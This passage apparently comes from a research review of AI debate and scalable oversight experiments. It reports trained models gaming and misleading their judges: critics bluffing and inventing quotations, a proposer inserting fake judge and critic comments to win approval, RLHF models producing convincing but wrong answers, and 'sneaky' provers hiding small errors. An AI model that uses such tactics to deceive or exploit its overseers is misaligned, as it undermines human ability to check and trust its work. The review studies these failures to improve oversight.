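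A word limit is crude, however, because some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so it may suppress good objections along with the bluster. The critic also still has the advantage of seeing the solution first. It can tailor its attack to that solution, while the proposer must write one that will survive any attack. The researchers partly welcome this imbalance because it forces the proposer to give a very convincing solution, but they admit that the critic's behaviour doesn't inspire confidence.

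### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

A judge that can solve most of the problems itself may not need much help from a debate, so Kenton and colleagues tested debate with the weakened judge from their experiment with misleading prompts. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable than those of the ordinary judge.

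With the weakened judge, allowing the proposer a rebuttal made it nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start, but they deteriorated at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the starting level. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, they had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

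In its rebuttals, the proposer also used bold type and capitals and made accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge relied more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal. Perhaps the emphasis on the two sides cancelled out, leaving only the mathematics to distinguish them, but nobody has tested this.

The improvement is consistent with the complaint that the critic had the last word in the Qwen runs, but speaking order may not have been the cause, because a rebuttal also gives the judge more information. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals from debates about code and logic barely changed the quality of the verdicts. However, their debaters hadn't been trained to debate, and a rebuttal may be more useful once training has taught the critic to bluff.

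### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

Both experiments produced a better proposer and a critic that exploited the judge, but the judge's verdicts became much worse in one and stayed fairly stable in the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and that recognising correct solutions was also almost too easy. They think this is why the other team weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words.

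Easy problems could also encourage a critic to bluff. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most 5% of debates. To win more, it must persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. In the Gemini debates, about a quarter of the solutions were wrong even when the proposer was at its best. A critic could therefore win up to about a quarter of debates by objecting only to real mistakes, although bluffing about the correct solutions could still have won more debates.

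The strength of the judge also mattered, but it can't fully explain the results. In the Qwen experiment, even a judge as capable as the debaters gradually rejected more correct solutions. The Gemini judge held up better, even though it was weaker than its debaters for most of training.

A Qwen critic could also write several times as much as the Gemini critics, and could do so twice in four-turn debates. The clearest evidence that length matters comes from the preliminary Gemini runs, where the critic came to dominate the debates when it had no word limit.

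The judges' instructions may also have mattered. Kenton and colleagues told their judges to decide only whether the final answer was correct, to ignore persuasive language, and to remember that the critic had to look for flaws even in correct solutions. The Qwen critic often complained that a solution fell short of a complete proof, which would be irrelevant under those instructions. The Qwen researchers were unsure whether they had defined the judge's options well. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed.

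### Training outside mathematics

There is less evidence from other subjects. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on prover-estimator debates about reading passages. The prover barely moved from its starting policy and its reward stayed negative or close to zero, so the measurements show little of the exploitation that the paper's abstract describes.

The 3-billion-parameter model also struggled to take part in the debates at all. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. A prover has to be able to construct a coherent argument before it can hide a flaw in one. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short to save computation, which left little room for obfuscation. Their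 results are better evidence of how hard it is to train small models on a complicated protocol than of what a capable debater would learn.

In control runs by Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026), a Qwen model that had been fine-tuned to give wrong answers regained much of its accuracy through self-play debate on general-knowledge questions.

All these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues want to move on to tasks without clear answers, such as open-ended research, using a stronger model's judgement in place of an answer key. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk in such tasks than in mathematics.

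### Honest arguments, judge exploits and possible obfuscation

None of the tactics that researchers have reported so far fits the definition of an obfuscated argument. The table sorts the main tactics.

| Tactic | Which debaters learned it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting more evidence | Llama debaters with assigned answers | Mostly honest argument |
| Pointing out real mistakes and skipped steps | Gemini critic | Honest argument |
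| Writing longer critiques | Gemini critic before word limits | Judge exploit |
| Using harsh or emphatic language | Qwen and Gemini critics, and the Gemini proposer in rebuttals | Judge exploit |
| Agreeing at first, then reversing in the last speech | Qwen critic | Judge exploit |
| Quibbling over the wording of a problem | Gemini critic | Judge exploit, with little success |
| Inventing quotations and misreadings | Gemini critic facing a weakened judge | Judge exploit |
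| Taking shortcuts or calling a problem flawed | Gemini proposer | Possible obfuscation, but probably not |

Quoting evidence is only mostly honest, because half of the debaters who did it were defending a wrong answer and could quote selectively to mislead. But their opponents had the same story and could quote passages that supported the other answer.

The invented quotations are lies, but they are poor examples of obfuscation because anyone can compare them with the solution and see that they are false. The tactic worked because the weakened judge didn't make that comparison and because the critic had the last word in formats without a rebuttal.

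The proposer's shortcuts are harder to classify. Even late in debate training, the Gemini proposer sometimes skipped steps, which can conceal mistakes. The critic could easily see that a step was missing but might not have known whether the proposer could fill it in. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was wrong, and pointing out a gap doesn't settle that. The critic's position somewhat resembles that of an honest debater who suspects an error but can't prove it. However, a short solution with an obvious gap lacks the many plausible steps that make an obfuscated argument hard to search, and there is no sign that the proposer used gaps to defend wrong answers more often as training went on.

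A long critique might conceivably have contained a real obfuscated argument against a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues attribute the success of long critiques to the judge's preference for length, which is the simpler explanation. The word limits that ended this exploit would also have prevented a critic from making a thirty-step argument. They did not limit the length of the proposer's solution, so the proposer had more room to obfuscate than the critic did.

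One prompt instructed the Gemini critic to do something that sounds a little like obfuscation. If the critic couldn't find a mistake, it was to tell the judge which part of the solution most deserved attention rather than concede, because it might have missed one. In one debate before the weakened judge, a critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. A dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example also insists that there must be an error somewhere, but he supports this with an argument. The critic had only a suspicion, and may have voiced it only because the prompt told it to.

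The critics' behaviour fits the prediction that debaters will find easy ways to exploit the judge before they discover anything as elaborate as obfuscation. The proposers fit the more optimistic view better, since they became more accurate even as their critics learned to mislead. This difference is largely to be expected, because only the critic is rewarded for attacking correct solutions.

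## What reward hacking against AI judges says about obfuscation

A proposer that faces no critic can also exploit its judge. Developers already train models this way on tasks with no answer key, using one model to grade another's answers because hiring people would be slow and expensive. The graded model often gains reward through the judge's errors while its answers fail to improve or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. They have studied reward hacking much more than debate training. If it tended to produce mistakes that nobody can find, that would be a good reason to expect debate training to produce obfuscated arguments too.

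### A proposer without a critic

As a comparison for debate, Kenton and colleagues trained their proposer alone, using the same frozen judge. The proposer's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable.

The proposer's most common trick was to add remarks to its solution that posed as comments from the judge, or from a critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its outputs did this by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also asserted its answers with great authority, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but its reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated the proposer's steps. Training never changed the judge, so the reviews must have shrunk because of what the proposer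 wrote.

One published solution shows how shallow this reward hacking was. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters in the afternoon? The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, and that letter 9 then arrives and is typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The proposer then added remarks saying that the critic can't find flaws and that the judge finds the logic clean. The judge accepted the answer, although its own summary had the secretary typing letter 9 last, not first.

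The correct answer is 704. Letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. A critic could refute the solution with one example. If letters 2 and 5 are left at lunch, the secretary might type 5, then 9, then 2, which the proposer's count leaves out. Impersonation is even easier to expose, because the critic only has to say that the proposer wrote the remarks. None of this is obfuscation, because anyone who looks can see the flaws.

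The debate runs support this. A proposer trained against a critic did not show the same hacking behaviour late in training, although it still took shortcuts. The comparison is imperfect because the proposer trained more slowly in the debate runs, which gave it less chance to discover exploits.

A critic that sees a flaw may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and using the true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Debate can therefore fail on mistakes that the critic has found, even without obfuscation.

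They also tried two remedies without an opponent. In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The proposer hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write short numbered steps that the judge could easily check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

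### Which weaknesses training finds

Impersonation works about equally well on any question, which may partly explain why models learn it. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, a proposer trained on the true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. A proposer trained on the judge's verdicts showed a smaller gap in reward. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics, because a judge makes similar errors across questions while mathematical skills are more specific. Obfuscation is probably more like mathematics. The general method might carry over, but the debater needs plausible subclaims for each question and has to know enough about the subject to choose them.

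Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict, before training, which exploit a model would learn first. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using judges that sometimes accept replies with no content, such as a single punctuation mark. They calculated the "exposure" of each kind of empty reply by multiplying the number that the starting model would produce in a training step by the share that the judge would accept. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most readily did so in only six.

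The original model hardly ever produced such replies (19 times in almost 175,000 responses), so the researchers had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Without them, no exploit took hold in 300 steps. In the main runs, none took hold with an exposure below 1.92 accepted replies per step. With 256 responses per step, even a tactic that the judge always accepted would have to make up about 0.75% of responses to reach that level, so one that starts at one in a million is 7,500 times too rare. The threshold comes from one small model and fairly short runs and would differ in other setups, but it fits the expectation that debaters will find common tricks long before rare ones.

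Two of their other findings are less comforting. In four further runs, the more common of two exploits took hold first, although the judge accepted the other more often. By the end of three of those runs, the exploit that the judge accepted more often had replaced it. People who plan for the worst case worry about this kind of succession. Exploits also took hold only on hard problems, where people would most want to use debate. On those problems, an accepted trick is often the only attempt that earns any reward.

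Other reports of reward hacking describe similarly shallow tactics. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that rewrites prompts to raise a judge's scores began every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists wordiness, flattery and a model's praise of its own work among the features that judges mistakenly reward. Some of this research could hardly have found subtler tactics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, identifies hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of three stronger models, so it counts only hacks that the stronger models can detect.

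*QED* reports a subtler case, in which models sometimes prove a slightly different theorem from the one they were given, for example by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case. Every step of such a proof can be correct, so a critic who checks the steps one by one will find nothing wrong. But the critic can find the change with a single comparison, between the theorem proved and the original problem.

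### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

The best-known evidence that training can make mistakes harder for people to notice comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model usually learns from an automatic score that imitates people's judgements. The model had two tasks: choosing between two answers to a question about a long passage and arguing for the choice, and writing a program. For the reading task, the researchers tried two scoring models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

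They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. After training, the judges approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more likely to be correct. The table shows how often the judges accepted a model's work on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

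| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted themselves less. Some of their arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect. The trained models' programs were more tangled, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong.

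These mistakes are closer to obfuscation than impersonation is, because the misleading part is in the argument itself. But they were hard to find for a person in a hurry, which is a much lower standard than obfuscation requires. An opponent with the passage could show that a quotation was invented. The programming problems came with 34 tests on average, and a wrong program fails at least one of them. The tangled programs come closest to obfuscation, because their mistakes took more work to find. Wen and colleagues did not test whether a model as capable as the one that wrote the programs could still have found them.

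Later work has also cast doubt on the study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages short. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The scoring models did not see the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the critics repeated the original training, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

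Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and its scorer, switched to a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. For programming, they found that the training had cut about 35% of the prompts short and limited the length of the programs. That limit may have encouraged dense code, so the tangled programs might have had little to do with misleading anyone.

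According to the critics, the original paper's first author defended not giving the scorer the passage by saying that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates couldn't read the story either. But those judges could see which quotations matched the story, and in a debate they also heard from the other side.

A narrower lesson still applies to debate. A model that can't work out the right answer can raise its reward only by sounding right. Once the model could work out the answer, accuracy improved and the problem went away. This is encouraging for questions that debaters can learn to answer, but less so for questions at the limit of their knowledge, where obfuscation was always the greatest worry.

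### Provers rewarded for hiding mistakes

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, deliberately trained a model to hide mistakes. The task was grade-school mathematics, and all the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. Each round had two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds and the true answers.
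2. A much larger model, the prover, learned to convince that verifier. Half the time its prompt told it to be helpful, and it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. The other half, its prompt told it to be "sneaky", and it earned reward for incorrect ones.

The next round's verifier also trained on the new solutions, including the latest deceptive ones. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. Its early solutions often had several obvious errors, while later ones had fewer and smaller errors, such as turning one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. The researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of each solution separately. The average rating rose from round to round, but the lowest rating stayed very low.

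A mostly sound argument with one bad step looks a lot like the ten-level logical example. But the low rating means that GPT-4 could find the bad step by checking each part of the solution, and that kind of check wouldn't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The prover had learned to make its mistakes smaller, which helps hide them from a hurried reader, but not to put them where a capable reader couldn't find them.

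People also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions in later rounds, although they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. They worked under a tight time limit, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that this was a pilot study with design flaws.

The sneaky prover was told to give wrong solutions, and only solutions that were wrong when checked against the true answers earned the full reward. A debater that must defend a false answer has a similar incentive, but one that may choose its side does not. Another version of the experiment, closer to ordinary training, had no roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Accuracy fell below 20% when the verifier was weak, so the prover learned to exploit the verifier's errors without being told to. But in another flawed pilot study, people found solutions from later rounds no harder to judge. The evidence for increasingly subtle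 mistakes therefore comes only from the version in which the prover was told to be wrong.

Later projects have also trained models to make mistakes on purpose. *SPC* (2025) trains one model to replace a correct step with a wrong one and another model to catch it. A replacement counts as wrong only if a model finishes the problem correctly at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the replacement. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the sneaky model the right answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to get it wrong. These methods are good for training critics, but they can't show whether a model would start hiding mistakes on its own.

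Kirchner and colleagues also found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poor settings could also explain the result. A critic in self-play could have the same problem. When they trained a prover on the true answers with no verifier, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. A model can therefore learn to write arguments that are hard to check even when training does not reward it for misleading anyone.

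### Whether exploits of AI judges work on people

Debate is supposed to help people as well as AI judges, so it matters whether the same tactics fool both. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In debates, two copies defended opposite claims, and in consultancy the judge could question a single copy. The researchers recruited 507 people for the whole study, selected so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after each exchange. The instructions for the AI judges in the table did not include a false belief.

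| Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 85% → 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | not tested | 72% → 48% |

Debate helped people and GPT-5.2, but it made the small Gemma model much less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, though that could be chance. An AI judge's failures therefore don't reliably predict how people would do. But the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. The debaters also hadn't been trained to win, so they hadn't learned exploits that could carry over from AI judges to people. The results show that judges differ, but they don't show that people would resist a debater trained against an AI judge.

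The two older studies provide more direct evidence. They used an automatic training signal, and people judged the results afterwards. Both studies are flawed, but they suggest that believable false evidence and small mistakes worked on people too. Impersonation probably wouldn't fool people, because they would notice that the proposer had written the judge's remarks, but nobody has tested this. Even an exploit that works on one AI judge doesn't always work on another, as with the Llama models trained without an opponent.

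An obfuscated argument should work on almost any judge, because it depends on a flaw that nobody can find rather than on one judge's habits. A tactic that stops working when developers change the judge is therefore unlikely to be obfuscation.

### What follows for debate training

Reward hacking shows that a model can discover a strategy as odd as obfuscation without a person suggesting it. The Gemini proposer's prompt mentioned a judge and an opponent, but nobody told it to write the judge's lines. Within a third of the run, the reward had led it to do so almost always. If a model sometimes exploits a judge's weakness by accident, developers should expect training to teach it to do so regularly.

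Reward hacking against a judge is much weaker evidence that a model would learn to produce flaws that an equally capable opponent can't locate. A proposer trained without a critic has no reason to hide its mistakes from one. Impersonation already wins, so the run would probably look the same whether or not the model could have learned to obfuscate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that debate training would produce obfuscated arguments, and expects to see shallow tricks in 95% of single-player runs whether or not it would. Seeing such tricks should leave their estimate at 20%.

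A frozen judge makes the same errors throughout training, so a trick that works once will keep working on most questions. But a critic in self-play can learn to point out the tricks it recognises, so the mistakes that remain are the ones it misses.

Kirchner and colleagues came closest to testing where that leads, because their verifiers also learned from earlier deceptions. Against some verifiers, the prover's mistakes became subtler. But against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, none of the three kinds of attack they tried succeeded after the first round, even with 8,000 training steps. So a better verifier can defeat the prover on grade-school problems. Those problems are short and every step can be checked, so the prover eventually runs out of places to hide a mistake. The physics debates were worrying because the dishonest debater did not seem to run out of such places.

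## Whether experiments so far could have detected obfuscated arguments

No published experiment has found a trained debater using an obfuscated argument. However, most of the researchers were measuring something else, and the lack of findings is reassuring only if they would have noticed such an argument.

### What a convincing case would look like

Barnes and Christiano defined obfuscated arguments by what each debater knows and what the judge can see. Going by their definition, a convincing case would have to meet four conditions:

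1. The argument's conclusion is false.
2. The opponent can tell that it is false.
3. The opponent can't find the flaw, even after working about as hard to find it as the author worked to write the argument.
4. The judge hears both sides and is still undecided or fooled.

Suppose a debater argues in forty steps that a bridge can carry a certain load, when it can't. If the opponent also believes the argument, both debaters have made the same mistake. If she knows that the bridge would collapse but spends only a minute on the forty steps, someone more patient might have found the flaw. If she can't find the flaw but still convinces the judge that the bridge would collapse, perhaps by describing a similar bridge that did, the argument hasn't misled the judge.

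The condition about effort is the hardest to test, because another search might find a flaw that the first one missed. For example, OSVerify, the proof checker, found a false claim that twelve ordinary checks had missed. Researchers can at least report how much computation a search used, and test the critic on similar arguments in which they have planted mistakes. If the critic finds 90% of the planted mistakes but only 10% of the mistakes in a trained debater's winning arguments, the debater has probably learned to hide them. Finding few of either would show only that the critic is weak.

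The physics debates meet the first two conditions because both debaters knew which answer was wrong. They do not meet the condition on effort, because nobody systematically gave the arguments to other experts.

### Why accuracy and win rates are not enough

Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right or how often a debater wins, but neither number shows why a judge went wrong. If a judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% during training, the debaters may have learned to write in capital letters, or they may have learned to hide flaws that nobody can find. Kenton and colleagues count any decline in agreement between verdicts and true answers as reward hacking, so their measure wouldn't distinguish obfuscation from bluster. They also examined the debates themselves, partly with automated help, but they acknowledge that they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking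 debate prevents, or how these appear in individual solutions.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) makes the related argument that earlier experiments compared debate with the wrong baseline, because judge accuracy is equivalent to the paper's own measure when two debaters speak simultaneously, but not in consultancy.

Some experiments gave debaters little opportunity to obfuscate. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes reading-comprehension debates in which an opponent who had read the story could usually answer a false claim by quoting the relevant passage.

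In other experiments, the verdict doesn't show whether the critic found the flaw, so the win rate doesn't distinguish critics that found it and lost from critics that never found it. The critics in the best-of-N experiment by Arcadia Alignment had no private reasoning, so they had to look for mistakes while addressing the judge. They often announced several flaws, realised they were wrong, and only then found a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

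### A critic that knew more than it could show

One experiment by Kenton and colleagues produced something that looks a little like obfuscation. They froze the proposer and used the true answers to train the critic, which learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including solutions to new problems. A second version rewarded the critic for getting the judge to the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. In this version, the critic learned only slowly.

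An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument also knows that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge why. The critic might have been in this position if it recognised wrong answers by solving the problems itself, without finding the proposer's mistake.

Kenton and colleagues instead suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent. Both explanations are plausible. In the main runs, the instructions warned the judge that the critic had to look for flaws even in correct solutions. If the judge had the same instructions here, it would have been sceptical of valid objections too.

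Inconsistency could slow learning a lot. Suppose a better critique raises the chance that each vote is correct from 50% to 55%, and the judge votes eight times on each critique. Even if the votes are independent, it takes roughly a hundred side-by-side comparisons to tell the better kind of critique from the worse with any confidence.

The task was also harder than finding a flaw. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that a critic or judge who finds a flaw may therefore have to derive the correct answer from scratch.

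The comparison between knowing and showing is only rough, because the two versions rewarded different tasks and their learning curves are not on the same scale. The frozen proposer had also never trained against this critic, so any flaw that was hard to find was probably an accident. Reading the failed critiques would be the best way to choose between the explanations. If the critic named real mistakes and the judge ignored them, the judge is at fault. If the critic reached the right answer by another route but couldn't say what was wrong with the proposer's solution, that is closer to obfuscation. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse these debates in detail.

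The critic's private reasoning could also help in the main runs. The word limit there may have kept the critic from explaining some subtle flaws it had found, and a researcher who looked only at the verdicts could mistake these for flaws the critic never found.

### When the judge simply believes the critic

A weaker judge does sometimes benefit from what a critic knows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used debaters that had not been trained to debate. A proposer solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a critic chose whether to agree with the solution. The judge, who could see the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the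 five pairs of debater and judge, and made no clear difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at classifying solutions. In the other two, they were about equally good, and the judge often summarised what the critic said instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B, the judge in one of these two pairs, had done its own checking in 67–82% of them without a critic and only 16–31% with one.

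Judges that appeared to check may not have been much more independent. In a June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues reported that for three pairs, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was between 78% and 90% when the critic was right and between 47% and 56% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably just accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, although their prompts told them to verify the solution themselves. One of these judges belonged to a successful pair, and the earlier review had found it checking in nearly every case.

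A judge like this could conceal obfuscation from the experimenters. Suppose the proposer gives an obfuscated argument, the critic can reply only that the answer is wrong, and the judge believes the critic and rejects the answer. The result counts as a success for debate, although nobody found the flaw. Believing the critic works only as long as the critic is honest. Once a critic has learned in training to condemn every solution, the judge can infer nothing from its opinion alone and needs to see the flaw.

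Julian Michael raised a similar concern in a comment on the update. He thought a critic that can agree with the proposer was more like extra help for a grader than adversarial debate, which researchers most need to test. Elasky and colleagues replied that they hope to train models in both settings.

Elasky and colleagues write that the obfuscation problem does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes a different structure and particular gaps in computing power. That is a fair point about the theory, but even when one critique follows one solution, the solution could contain a flaw that the critic can't find. Their results show little about how often this happened. Most of the critics' errors were accepting bad solutions, especially on the grid puzzles. Those cases don't meet the second condition, because the critic judged the solution correct.

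### Small models that failed to learn

Guan and Hou's experiment, which trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, came closest to testing a defence against obfuscation. The prover barely moved from its starting policy, so the result is a failure to learn rather than the exploitation their abstract describes. They acknowledge that a prover that never learned would probably have behaved much the same, winning occasionally by chance.

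The estimator also learned little, and its accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend. The largest model took four days to train for 120 iterations and showed the same problems. Guan and Hou argue that a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training caused the failure, and that small scale alone does not explain it. Their experiments can't establish this without a larger model that succeeded or failed for a clearer reason. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the limitations of their work.

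Even a capable prover would have had trouble obfuscating in this setup. A stronger model labelled the subclaims true or false, and those labels determined the rewards. If the labels were accurate, they would have exposed the false subclaim that has to stay hidden in an obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the labels, whereas the theory requires its payoff to be the exact opposite of the prover's.

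They did not measure obfuscation and had no set of arguments with hidden flaws to test it on. They suggest running such a test only after training is stable, with deep debates and subclaims that are much harder to check than to make. That order makes sense for provers that can't yet build a coherent argument.

### Looking harder at fewer debates

In 2025, Irving wrote that experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that this had led to too little empirical work on the details. Barnes agreed, and wanted experiments with well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. Barnes also thought a protocol should have to produce the correct answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing such a margin requires many debates,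 so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

Suppose 2% of debates contain an obfuscated argument, and the judge is right 90% of the time in ordinary debates but can only guess in these. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a researcher would need more than 20,000 debates from this set and as many from a set with no obfuscated arguments. But a sample of 150 debates from the first set has a 95% chance of containing at least one obfuscated argument, and a few experts who studied those 150 carefully might notice an argument they couldn't refute.

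A standard of 99% reliability would also reveal the problem better than a comparison with consultancy does, because a protocol can beat consultancy by ten points and still fail on every question where obfuscation is possible. The OpenAI team aimed for judges who were right more than 90% of the time, and Irving thought this high standard set their experiments apart from some later ones.

Deep judging takes a lot of resources, however, and researchers still need questions on which obfuscation could work. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the 2025 safety case sketch, suggested asking whether a given textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. The dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is correct but uses unusual techniques. The honest debater then has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, which depends on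 mathematical taste. Pfau intended these questions as a stand-in for research advice, and as a way to see how often honest debaters can find stable arguments.

The proposal has the advantage that both debaters know the answer and the experimenters can look it up. The debaters presumably couldn't be allowed to show the judge certified quotations, because that would end the dispute immediately. But the dishonest debater's alternative proof may contain no mistake, so there may be no hidden flaw to search for. If honest debaters lost, that would show that they can't always put what they know into a convincing argument, but not that a model had learned to hide an error. Pfau was also unsure what independent evidence would look like on such questions.

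There does not seem to be a public dataset yet of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully obfuscate. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks outside researchers to build one. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists this as an established problem. Existing collections of faulty proofs and programs are a poor substitute, because somebody has already found the errors in them.

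### An experiment that would separate the three views

A useful experiment would need questions that debaters can answer correctly without being able to find every flaw in a wrong argument. Physics puzzles with a computer simulation could provide them. Both debaters would see what the simulation predicts for the main question, such as whether the water level rises when the ice melts, but the judge would see none of its results. The debaters could not run the simulation on any other question, so they would know the right answer but could not use the simulation to find which step of a wrong argument fails. The experimenters could run it on individual steps afterwards to locate the flaw, at least for steps that describe something physical. They should include only puzzles for which the starting model can sometimes explain the correct answer, since otherwise the honest debater would have no argument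 to make.

The proposer would choose which answer to defend, and both sides would have enough space for a long argument. The experimenters would then carry out two kinds of training run:

- **Ordinary runs** would start from a standard model.
- **Seeded runs** would start from a copy that had been fine-tuned on obfuscated arguments, so that it used one in about a tenth of its debates.

Lyu and colleagues used a similar method when they added rare exploits to a model's training data. Whenever a judge exploit became common, the experimenters would correct the judge and continue training.

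At regular intervals, the experimenters would collect false arguments that had survived the debate and search each one for its flaw. The search could use ten times the proposer's computation, a critic from a different model family and, for a smaller sample, physicists with several hours to work. An argument would count as obfuscated only if the search failed and a new judge was also undecided or fooled. The same search would have to find most of the mistakes the experimenters had planted in other arguments.

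| View | Ordinary runs | Seeded runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest debaters | False answers become rare | Obfuscation dies out |
| Cheaper failures first | False answers win through judge exploits, and the search finds their flaws | Obfuscation survives, at least after the experimenters close the exploits |
| Worst case | Flaws that the search can't find become common | Obfuscation spreads |

The seeded runs would test whether debate rewards obfuscation once a model knows how to do it, and the ordinary runs would test whether models learn it during training. If obfuscation disappeared even in the seeded runs, a low starting frequency could not be the only reason it is rare elsewhere. If it spread in the seeded runs but never appeared in the ordinary ones, developers would have reason to worry about longer runs and more capable models. The worst-case row describes people who expect training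 to select for obfuscation. Someone who wants guarantees only as a precaution need not predict any of these results.

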